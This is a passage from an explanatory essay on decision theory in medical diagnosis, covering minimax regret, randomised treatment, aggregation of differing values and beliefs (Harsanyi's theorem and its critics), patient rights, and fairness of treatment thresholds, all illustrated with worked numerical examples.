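All of this assumes that the doctor can name a mean for the prevalence. A doctor may be sure only that the prevalence lies between 5% and 15%, and unwilling to say that any figure in that range is more likely than another. The main alternative to a Bayesian rule is then to minimise *maximum regret*, as Manski and Tetenov did when choosing trial sizes. Regret is the loss compared with the best action for the true prevalence, and the doctor picks the rule whose largest regret over the range is smallest.

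Positive results justify treatment throughout this range and negative ones never do, so only the doubtful results are in question. Treating people with doubtful results has its largest regret at a prevalence of 5%, where it loses 5.9 units per 1,000 people. Not treating them has its largest regret at 15%, where it misses a gain of 7.4 units. Of these two rules, treating has the smaller maximum regret, so the doctor should choose it. Dominitz and Manski give a simple test for such choices: treat if the midpoint of the possible probabilities of illness is above the treatment threshold. After a doubtful result, these probabilities range from 5.9% to 17.5%, and their midpoint of 11.7% is just above the 11.1% threshold.

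The doctor can lower the maximum regret by treating a randomly chosen share s of the patients with doubtful results. The regret is then 5.9s at a prevalence of 5% and 7.4(1 − s) at 15%. The two are equal when s is about 56%, which gives a maximum regret of 3.3.

| Action after a doubtful result | Regret at 5% | Regret at 15% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Never treat | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
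| Treat 56% at random | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

(As with other worst-case criteria, the answer depends a little on timing. A doctor who does the calculation only after seeing a doubtful result would treat 55%.)

A Bayesian would reply that randomising never beats the better of the two simple rules, whatever the mean prevalence. Above 9.4% the doctor should treat everyone with a doubtful result, and below 9.4% the doctor should treat none of them. A doctor with a mean of 10% who randomises gives up an expected 0.33 units per 1,000 people to cut the largest possible loss from 5.9 to 3.3. That is a small expected loss, but an expected utility maximiser has no reason to accept it, because expected utility already weights the largest loss by its probability.

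The best share also depends heavily on the ends of the range. Lowering the upper end from 15% to 10% cuts it from 56% to 11%. Someone who can't say whether 8% is more likely than 12% may find it just as hard to justify a range that includes 15% but not 16%.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to soften this boundary. They give each state a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it counts as possible, and weight the regret in that state by the number. These numbers aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1. If prevalences of 5% and 10% count fully but 15% gets only 0.5, the best share to treat at random falls from 56% to 39%. The method is for people who feel unable to form a credible prior, but the numbers are just as subjective as a prior, and it isn't yet known whether decision makers will find them easier to supply.

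Randomising also raises an ethical objection. Two patients with the same test result and the same preferences would receive different care because of a draw, and the doctor could not tell either of them that it was the better choice for that patient. Clinical trials also assign care by chance, but the evidence they produce about the treatment can justify this. Here the unknown quantity is the prevalence, which the hospital can learn by counting test results whether or not it randomises treatment. After 1,000 tests it would know the prevalence to within a few percentage points, which would remove much of the case for randomising.

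### Four groups and a wrong model

Maximum regret is also useful for comparing prediction models without a prior. Dominitz and Manski applied it to a population of four equally large groups, such as age bands. A planner observes each person's group and chooses surveillance or aggressive treatment. Treatment removes the effect of the disease, so everyone treated has the same utility, on a scale where an untreated healthy person has 1 and an untreated ill person has 0. If that utility is 0.3, for example, treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 70%.

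The planner knows nothing about the risk in any group. Dominitz and Manski let each group's risk take any of 21 values from 0 to 100%, giving 194,481 possible states of the world. They considered a correct model, which estimates each group's risk separately, and four models that are wrong in general. For each combination of model and threshold, they looked for the state with the highest regret. The table gives the maximum regret per person with unlimited data.

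| Model | Same utility of treatment (0.5) in all groups, threshold 50% | Utilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, best single threshold | Same utilities, each group's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each group | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| One average risk for everybody | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Logistic curve | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Yes-or-no classifier | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
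| No data at all | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The middle column shows the risk of writing a single threshold for everybody into a guideline. When treatment is more burdensome for some groups than for others, even a perfect model with a single threshold has a higher maximum regret (0.28) than choosing for each group on its utilities alone (0.20). Giving each group its own threshold reduces the perfect model's regret to zero.

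Adjusting the threshold to suit a flawed model helps only a little here. In the first column, the straight line has a maximum regret of 0.34 at the theoretically correct threshold of 50% and 0.30 at a threshold of 30% or 70%, still much higher than the right model's.

These figures cover every possible pattern of risk, including a disease that strikes everyone in the first and third age bands and no one in the second and fourth, which no straight line could fit. When Dominitz and Manski allowed only patterns in which the risk never falls from one group to the next, the maximum regret fell from 0.34 to 0.08 for the straight line and from 0.31 to 0.05 for the logistic curve. This comparison is more relevant for most diseases and age bands, and it makes the common models look much less dangerous.

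Dominitz and Manski repeated the exercise with samples of only 10 people per group. With the right threshold, the separate estimates had a maximum regret of 0.04, so very little data was enough to do well. Some wrong combinations did better with 40 people than with unlimited data. Suppose the right threshold is 50%, a planner wrongly uses 10%, and a group's true risk is 15%. With unlimited data, the planner wrongly treats this group every time. With 10 people, the estimate exceeds 10% only 46% of the time, so chance prevents more than half of the mistakes. Dominitz and Manski suspect that chance variation in the sample has some of the same effect as deliberate randomising. A better threshold would remove the mistake altogether.

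### Illness that comes in degrees

A model with only two states, ill and healthy, can also mislead when all its numbers are correct. Suppose half of the 100 ill people in the running example have a severe form, with a utility of 0.10 if untreated, and half have a mild form, with a utility of 0.70 if untreated. Treatment brings both groups to 0.80, so the average benefit is still 0.40. Suppose also that severe cases usually test positive and mild ones often give a doubtful result.

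| Result | Severe | Mild | Healthy | Net gain from treating, two states | Net gain from treating, three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 42 | 18 | 45 | +21.75 | +28.95 |
| Doubtful | 5 | 25 | 225 | +0.75 | −5.25 |
| Negative | 3 | 7 | 630 | −27.50 | −28.70 |

The number of ill people with each result is the same as before, and so are the likelihood ratios. But the ill people with doubtful results are mostly mild cases, who gain only 0.20 on average instead of 0.40. Treating them is a mistake that the two-state cutoff cannot detect. The general rule is to average the gain from treatment over every degree of illness, and to treat if

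**Σ P(degree | result) × gain(degree) > 0**

where the gain is negative for the healthy. The two-state cutoff gives the right answer if the test result depends only on whether a person is ill and not on how ill. A test with a spectrum effect breaks that condition, because it is better at finding advanced cases.

For a continuous measure such as glucose, the two-state model also wrongly assumes that the effect of treatment jumps at the diagnostic threshold. It assigns a loss of H to treating a person with a true level of 6.9 and a gain of B to treating a person with 7.1, although the two hardly differ. If the gain instead rises linearly with the true level, the doctor needs only the mean of that level given the measurement, by the same argument as for an uncertain prior. If that gain is zero at 7.0, a patient whose true level is equally likely to be 6.0 or 8.4 has a mean of 7.2 and should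 be treated.

Sometimes the line between the two states is itself a treatment threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of true ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which doctors in England and Wales classed as "high" above 10% when deciding whether to offer statins. If a two-state model treated "high risk" as the illness, who counts as ill would already depend on someone else's judgement about harms and benefits.

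## What can the rule do when people disagree about values?

Two doctors who accept the same prior and the same test figures can still want different rules if their ratios of harm to benefit differ. At a prevalence of 10%, the best rules are:

| Ratio of harm to benefit (H/B) | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | Treat everybody |
| 0.016 to 0.133 | Treat after a positive or doubtful result |
| 0.133 to 1.33 | Treat after a positive result |
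| Above 1.33 | Treat nobody |

Many disagreements about values don't change who gets treated. People with ratios of 0.02 and 0.13 treat the same patients, even though their ratios differ more than sixfold. People with ratios of 0.13 and 0.14 disagree about whether to treat patients with doubtful results, but the choice matters little to either. If B is 0.40, treating all 255 people with doubtful results loses 0.6 units by the values of someone with a ratio of 0.14, and 33 units by the values of someone with a ratio of 0.5.

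The boundaries move with the prevalence, so two people who agree on a rule can disagree when the illness becomes rarer. Ratios of 0.05 and 0.10 lead to the same rule at a prevalence of 10%. At 5%, a doubtful result justifies treatment only for ratios below 0.063, so the person with a ratio of 0.05 would treat and the person with a ratio of 0.10 would not.

### When one rule has to serve everybody

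If a treatment affects only the patient who takes it, nobody needs a common ratio. The laboratory can report the probability of illness, as Jeffrey wanted, and each patient can have their own cutoff.

Other decisions bind people with different values. A regulator that refuses a drug refuses it for everyone. Approval binds people less, because patients with a high H/B can decline the drug, but it still affects those who cannot judge the drug for themselves and those who pay for it through taxes or insurance. A screening programme usually has one cutoff for recalling people. When a treatment is scarce, giving a dose to one patient leaves one fewer for the others.

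Suppose Maya and Tom have to choose one rule for the group of 1,000. Both put the benefit at 0.40. Maya puts the harm at 0.05, as in the running example, and Tom puts it at 0.60. Tom's ratio is 1.5, so he would treat nobody. The simplest compromise is to average their utilities.

| Rule | Maya's net gain | Tom's net gain | Average | Average if Tom's scale is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
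| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat after a positive result | +21.75 | −3 | +9.4 | −4.1 |
| Treat after a positive or doubtful result | +22.5 | −126 | −51.8 | −618.8 |

The average of Maya's and Tom's utilities favours treating people with positive results. But if Tom multiplied all his utilities by ten, his own choices would stay the same, while the average would favour treating nobody. To use this average, Maya and Tom need a reason to count one unit on his scale as equal to one unit on hers.

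They don't need a precise weight. Treating only after a positive result has the highest weighted total as long as Tom's weight is between 1/164 of Maya's and 7.25 times hers. Compared with their first choices, Maya loses only 0.75 units and Tom only 3, each measured by their own utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three premises, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out as follows:

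- Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility.
- The preferences of whoever decides for society satisfy them too.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if somebody prefers one option and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too. Economists call this the *Pareto principle*.

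It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

**W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b**

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof almost without mathematics. Here is a version with Maya and Tom as patients who could each receive some benefit. Compare two gambles. In one, a fair coin decides whether both of them benefit or neither does. In the other, the coin decides which one of them benefits. Each person has a 50% chance of benefiting either way, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle society is indifferent too. Since society maximises expected utility,

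½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only Maya) + ½W(only Tom)

If we set W(neither) to zero, W(both) equals W(only Maya) plus W(only Tom). By the Pareto principle, society must rank every gamble that affects only Maya as she does, so W(only Maya) must be her utility times some constant. The same is true of Tom, so W(both) is a weighted sum of their utilities.

A critic who cares about equality might object to the proof because they prefer the first gamble, in which Maya and Tom always end up alike, to the second, in which one of them always misses out.

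Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato point out that people deciding for society could use different weights from one another and all still satisfy the three premises. The theorem therefore gives Maya and Tom a reason to add their utilities but doesn't settle whether to multiply Tom's by one or by ten.

### Putting two people on one scale

One way to fix the weights is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option has a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Tom then can't gain influence by multiplying his numbers. Economists call adding up these rescaled utilities *relative utilitarianism*.

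The result depends on which options are included. Suppose Maya and Tom are choosing only between treating nobody and treating after a positive result. Each rule gets 1 from one of them and 0 from the other, so the totals are equal, although Maya has 21.75 units at stake and Tom 3 on their original scales. Adding a third rule, which also treats doubtful results, breaks the tie even though that rule doesn't win. Treating after a positive result now scores 0.97 for Maya and 0.98 for Tom, and wins with 1.94 against 1 for each of the other rules.

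Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend this sort of dependence. They use an example from the economist David Pearce, in which four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 under a plan that leaves a fifth child to die of a curable illness. A simple count of preferences favours the extra toys by four to one, but the four children's gain looks tiny once we ask how each of them would feel about dying. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of relative utilitarianism, one that scales utilities by the options actually available and another that scales them by every option that could arise in that setting. The second version correctly favours saving the fifth child, but people must first agree on what those possible options are.

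Another approach is to look for a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable if there is a single yardstick, such as an extra unit of some good, that adds the same amount to everyone's utility. They show that several yardsticks may be available for the same people, and that using different ones can lead to different rankings of social choices. Suppose Maya's benefit and harm are 40 and 5 days of healthy life, and Tom's are 40 and 60. Adding the days favours treating people with positive results. If Tom is much richer than Maya and would pay ten times as much for a healthy day, adding the amounts of money favours treating nobody. Someone still has to decide whether to use days or money.

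Harsanyi thought people exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utilities between people. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he points out that someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert makes such a comparison when asking which friend would enjoy it most. We will often get these comparisons wrong, particularly for people from very different backgrounds, but he argues that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He conceded that comparison may be impossible in some cases, such as the pleasure others claim to get from esoteric abstract art. Pain, disability and the side effects of drugs are closer to what he called the ordinary calamities of life, so medicine is a relatively favourable case for his view.

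The economist Amartya Sen also objected that utilities describing which gambles a person accepts may not measure how well off that person is. Tom's harm of 0.60 could mean that needless treatment would make him suffer a great deal, or that he dislikes taking risks with his health. Both explanations produce the same choices, but only the first seems a good reason to give his harm more weight when other people's health is also at stake. Mongin and Pivato reply that Sen's argument shows only that these utilities might not measure welfare. They argue that further assumptions could make the utilities measure it, and that those assumptions should be assessed on their own merits.

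### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody accepts the same probabilities. Suppose Anne and Bob must decide together whether to treat a patient, without a test.

| | Probability of illness | Odds of illness | H/B | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 50% | 1.00 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Bob | 10% | 0.11 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Average of the two | 30% | 0.43 | 0.5 | No |

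Anne and Bob both want to treat, but a committee that averages their probabilities and their harm-to-benefit ratios does not. With the benefit set to 1 for both, Anne thinks there is a 50% chance of a harm of 0.9, an expected harm of 0.45. Bob thinks there is a 90% chance of a harm of 0.1, an expected harm of 0.09. These expected harms average 0.27, less than the average expected benefit of 0.30. Averaging the inputs first gives a 70% chance of a harm of 0.5, an expected harm of 0.35, which is more than the expected benefit of 0.30.

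Averaging their expected utilities would respect the agreement, but the committee would then not be acting on any single set of beliefs and values. With equal weights, Anne's utilities would count five times as much as Bob's if the patient is ill (0.5 against 0.1) and five ninths as much if the patient is healthy (0.5 against 0.9). The committee's values would therefore depend on whether the patient is ill, which it doesn't know.

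Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that this problem is general. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values, that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. A group can meet all these conditions only by taking its beliefs from one member, whatever the others think. Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 using Savage's theory. If two people have different utilities and different probabilities, no one who decides for them can maximise expected utility and always respect their unanimous preferences.

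### Does an agreement count if the reasons conflict?

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argued that society need not respect every unanimous agreement. He imagined a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Half expect it to end their old way of life and hope it will. The other half want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge only to make things a little more convenient. They agree about the bridge only because they disagree about both its effects and what would be good. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

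*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so to agree, each must think he has a better than 5 in 6 chance of winning. At least one of them is badly wrong, so their agreement does not oblige anyone else to approve of the duel.

The agreement between Anne and Bob is just as fragile. Anne wants treatment only if the probability of illness is above 47%, while Bob's threshold is 9%. If a survey found that 30% of such patients are ill, and both accepted it, Anne would refuse treatment and Bob would still want it. Overruling them now anticipates a disagreement that new evidence could reveal.

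Mongin concluded only that the agreement doesn't settle the matter, not that society should do the opposite of what everyone wants. There is also a case for respecting the agreement. If Anne and Bob were deciding on a treatment for themselves, had heard each other's reasons and still wanted it, an official who refused would be acting against the wishes of everyone affected. This argument is much weaker when they sit on a committee that decides for other patients.

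### Ways to combine beliefs and values

Most proposed repairs keep expected utility for the group and weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues require society to respect unanimity only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utilities and probabilities must then be weighted combinations of the individuals' utilities and probabilities, respectively. With equal weights, the group does not treat Anne and Bob's patient. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had noticed that averages can contradict unanimous experts in this way, and he thought the averages were right.

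When a group averages its members' probabilities, the rule it chooses beforehand can conflict with the decision it would make after the test, even if everyone uses Bayes' theorem correctly. Suppose the patient takes the three-result test and gets a doubtful result, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The group's treatment threshold is 33.3%, because its H/B is 0.5. If the group averages first and then updates, its prior of 30% becomes 34.0%, and it treats. If Anne and Bob update first, their probabilities become 54.5% and 11.8%, which average 33.2%, and the group doesn't treat.

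Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, avoids this by combining utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. With two states and equal weights, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the members' odds, so Anne's odds of 1 and Bob's of 1/9 give 1/3. After the doubtful result, the group's odds are 0.4 whether it combines beliefs before or after updating, and it doesn't treat. Dietrich proves that, if the combination is continuous and respects a minimal form of unanimity, only rules of this kind let a group maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' theorem.

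A third approach lets the group keep a range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who are unsure of their own probabilities and endorse an option only if it is better under all of them. Suppose a reform is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 70%. One politician puts the chance at 60% to 80% and another at 20% to 30%, so neither is confident enough to support it. A society that kept only the most optimistic figure, 80%, would adopt the reform anyway. Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by requiring society to consider every combination of its members' estimates, including 60% from the first politician and 30% from the second.

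But a range often doesn't settle which option to choose. One answer is to follow the experts when they agree and otherwise to choose the option with the best worst case. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, show that a government following this rule can make a choice that it will later regret whatever it learns in the meantime. They propose enlarging the set of beliefs until it is rectangular, in Epstein and Schneider's sense, which makes the government more cautious.

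Allowing people more flexible preferences does not easily avoid the impossibility, since *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends it to a broad class of such preferences. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if people's values are close enough, society can nearly respect unanimity without following just one person's preferences. The members of a hospital committee may well have values that close.

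Even people with identical values can agree for poor reasons if they hold different evidence. Mongin illustrated this with balls drawn from an urn, but it can also happen with two doctors. Suppose both start from a 5% prior and have a treatment threshold of 11.1%. Each has privately noticed a different symptom that is twice as common in the ill as in the healthy, so each arrives at 9.5% and votes against treatment. But if the symptoms are independent, together they raise the probability to 17.4%, and the patient should be treated. Averaging the doctors' probabilities or pooling them geometrically would still give 9.5%. The doctors should exchange their evidence before they vote, and after that any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about values.

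### Consent and rights

Some objections are to using a single utility function at all, rather than to the choice of one. Suppose a patient with a positive result refuses treatment. The refusal may show that the patient's H/B is above 1.33, in which case applying the rule with the patient's own values also leads to no treatment. Many people would add that the doctor must respect the refusal even if the patient has misjudged the odds.

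A right to refuse limits the doctor to rules that treat only people who agree, and the doctor picks the best of those. Giving treatment without consent an extra cost doesn't offer the same protection. If that cost is 0.30, whether the patient is ill or healthy, the benefit falls to 0.10 and the harm rises to 0.35, so the threshold becomes 78%. A doctor who is 90% sure of the illness would still treat by force. A larger cost would prevent this here, but a more effective treatment could always outweigh it.

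The limit on treating people who refuse can leave some patients worse off. If 10 of the 105 people with positive results refused by mistake, they would lose about 2.1 units in total. The limit also gives poor guidance under uncertainty. An unconscious patient might be one of the few who would refuse, so a doctor who would never risk violating a refusal could treat no unconscious patient at all. Even a defender of rights therefore has to say how probable a refusal must be to rule out treatment, which looks very much like setting a threshold.

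Rights matter more when the person who bears the harm is not the one who might benefit. In the running example, the rule needlessly treats 270 healthy people, but nobody knows beforehand who is healthy, and each person gains 0.0225 units on average by adopting it, so everyone can accept it as a good gamble. A rule that harms 270 people who were never at risk in order to help 90 others could have the same weighted sum, but a defender of rights would reject that rule even if the sum favoured it.

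### Priority for the worse off

Suppose a clinic has one dose left and two patients. The first has a utility of 0.40 without treatment and 0.80 with it. The second is much sicker, with a utility of 0.10 without treatment and 0.40 with it. The sum of utilities favours treating the first patient, who would gain 0.40, while the second would gain 0.30. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might instead add the square roots of the utilities, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to a person with lower utility. The totals are then 1.21 for treating the first patient and 1.26 for treating the second, so the second gets the dose.

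Now suppose two people know that each is equally likely to become either patient. Under the clinic's largest-gain rule, each has an even chance of a utility of 0.80 or 0.10, for an expected utility of 0.45. Under the priority rule, each is certain to have 0.40. Both people want the largest-gain rule, but a planner who adds the square roots of the patients' utilities would impose the priority rule.

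This is an instance of Harsanyi's theorem. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) write that planners who want more equality than the theorem allows have to choose between "irrationality and paternalism". They must either give up expected utility for society or overrule what everyone prefers for themselves.

The theorem does allow society to give some priority to the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider two people who could each have 5 units of well-being, or one could have 10 and the other none. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has the higher total utility, 4.5 against 3.2. People with this utility function would also prefer 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Under the theorem, the priority society gives to the worse off is therefore tied to how cautious people are about their own well-being. A defender of equality can answer that priority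 and caution are separate questions, since a person who loses a gamble at least had a chance of winning.

Harsanyi's other argument and the philosopher John Rawls's reply to it use a similar thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing which position in society they will occupy. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Harsanyi thought they would give every position the same probability and maximise expected utility, while Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it gives strange results in a clinic. Every rule except treating everybody leaves some ill person untreated, with a utility of 0.40. His principle would therefore require treating all 1,000 people, at a loss of 27.5 units compared with the best rule. It would still require treating everybody if only one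 person in a million were ill.

Fair chances are easier to accommodate. If two patients would gain equally from the last dose, the sum of utilities is the same whether the doctor gives it to a friend or tosses a coin. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi in 1967, because most people think the coin toss is fairer. A hospital can break such ties by lottery without losing any expected utility. If one patient would gain 0.41 and the other 0.40, a lottery lowers expected utility by 0.005, and the hospital has to decide whether fairness is worth that loss.

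### One threshold, unequal error rates

Suppose the illness affects 10% of one group and 5% of another, the test works equally well in both, and everyone has the utilities of the running example. A single treatment threshold of 11.1% then produces a different rule for each group.

| | Group with 10% prevalence | Group with 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cutoff | 1.125 | 2.375 |
| Best rule | Treat after a positive or doubtful result | Treat after a positive result |
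| Healthy people treated (false-positive rate) | 30% | 5% |
| Ill people left untreated | 10% | 40% |

Healthy people in the first group are six times as likely as those in the second to be treated unnecessarily, and ill people in the second group are four times as likely as those in the first to go untreated. People may disagree about whether this is unfair.

The argument for a single threshold is that it does the best for each patient. After a doubtful result, the probability of illness is 11.8% in the first group and 5.9% in the second. To equalise the error rates, the doctor would have to withhold treatment from patients with doubtful results in the first group or treat those in the second. Either change would make those patients worse off on average, by their own values.

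The objection to a single threshold is that a healthy person in the first group faces a high risk of needless treatment because other people in the group are ill. This objection is strong if the "treatment" is something others impose, such as compulsory isolation. The prevalence figures may also be biased. If doctors have tested the first group more often, they will have found more cases there, and the 10% may partly reflect the extra testing. A single threshold would then carry that bias into treatment decisions. Better data would remove the bias, which equal error rates would only hide.

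In this example, if the doctor treats only positive results in both groups, both have a false-positive rate of 5%, and the first group loses only 0.75 units per 1,000 people. Within that group, 30 ill people lose 12 units in total, while 225 healthy people avoid losing 11.25. If the first group had a prevalence of 20%, it would lose 14 units under the same rule. If the doctor instead treated doubtful results as well in both groups, the second group would lose 5.9 units.

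With equal error rates, if the doctor treats only after a positive result, a treated person has a 57% chance of being ill in the first group and a 39% chance in the second. When prevalences differ and the test is imperfect, no rule can equalize both the error rates and this chance. If a treatment is meant for the patients' own good and they may refuse it, the case for a single threshold is stronger, because the people whom equal error rates are supposed to protect would not choose them. If one group bears a burden for the sake of others, the individual's own expected gain no longer justifies the single threshold, and the difference between 30% and 5% needs a separate justification.

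### Uncertainty about the values themselves

Test results can correct a wrong prior, and data can also show how often a drug has side effects and how patients rate them. But a blood test is equally likely to come out positive whether or not the sicker patient deserves priority. On a question like that, every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so people who start with different answers will keep them however many tests they run.

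One option is to use a *probability distribution over values*, which works well when the uncertainty is about what a patient wants. Suppose an unconscious patient is equally likely to have Maya's values or Tom's, and we can compare their scales. The doctor should use the average harm of 0.325, which gives an H/B of 0.81, and treat only after a positive result. Over 1,000 such patients, this gains 9.4 units on average. If the doctor could ask each patient, the gain would be 11.25, so learning their values is worth about 1.9 units, roughly a twelfth of what the test is worth to a group with Maya's values.

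The same calculation is much shakier when the uncertainty is about which moral view is correct. A hospital could assign 50% probability to adding utilities and 50% to giving priority to the worse off by adding the square roots of utilities, but the two totals are in different units. The hospital would need an exchange rate between them, which is the problem of Tom's scale again. No evidence will ever correct the 50% either. The method is still useful because it makes people consider how much is at stake if a view they think unlikely turns out to be right.

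A *set of utilities* requires less agreement. As with a range of thresholds on a decision curve, a committee that can agree only that H/B is between 0.05 and 0.5 can still settle what to do after positive and negative results, but not after doubtful ones. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who each have a set of utility functions. If society also has to respect their shared refusals to endorse an option, it must form a weighted sum for every combination of the members' utility functions and cannot drop some to get a clearer answer. The set shows what remains unresolved, but the clinician must still decide whether to treat a patient with a doubtful result.

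The remaining option is to settle the ratio by a procedure that people accept as fair. Suppose five panel members favour ratios of 0.05, 0.10, 0.125, 0.4 and 1.5. If the panel used the median, 0.125, it would treat after positive and doubtful results. If it used the average, 0.435, it would treat only after a positive result. If the member who favours 1.5 claimed to favour 10, the average would rise to 2.1 and the panel would treat nobody, but the median would not change. Using the median therefore gives members no reason to exaggerate.

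But the median ignores how much each person stands to lose. A majority vote has the same weakness and would give Pearce's four children their extra toys. The average takes account of strong feelings but rewards people for overstating them. A panel can reduce these problems by hearing from the patients who would bear the harm, limiting the range of ratios members may propose, and leaving individual patients free to refuse. It still has to choose between the median and the average, and that choice involves values too. The members will find it easier to choose fairly before they know one another's ratios, since afterwards each can work out which method gives the answer they want.
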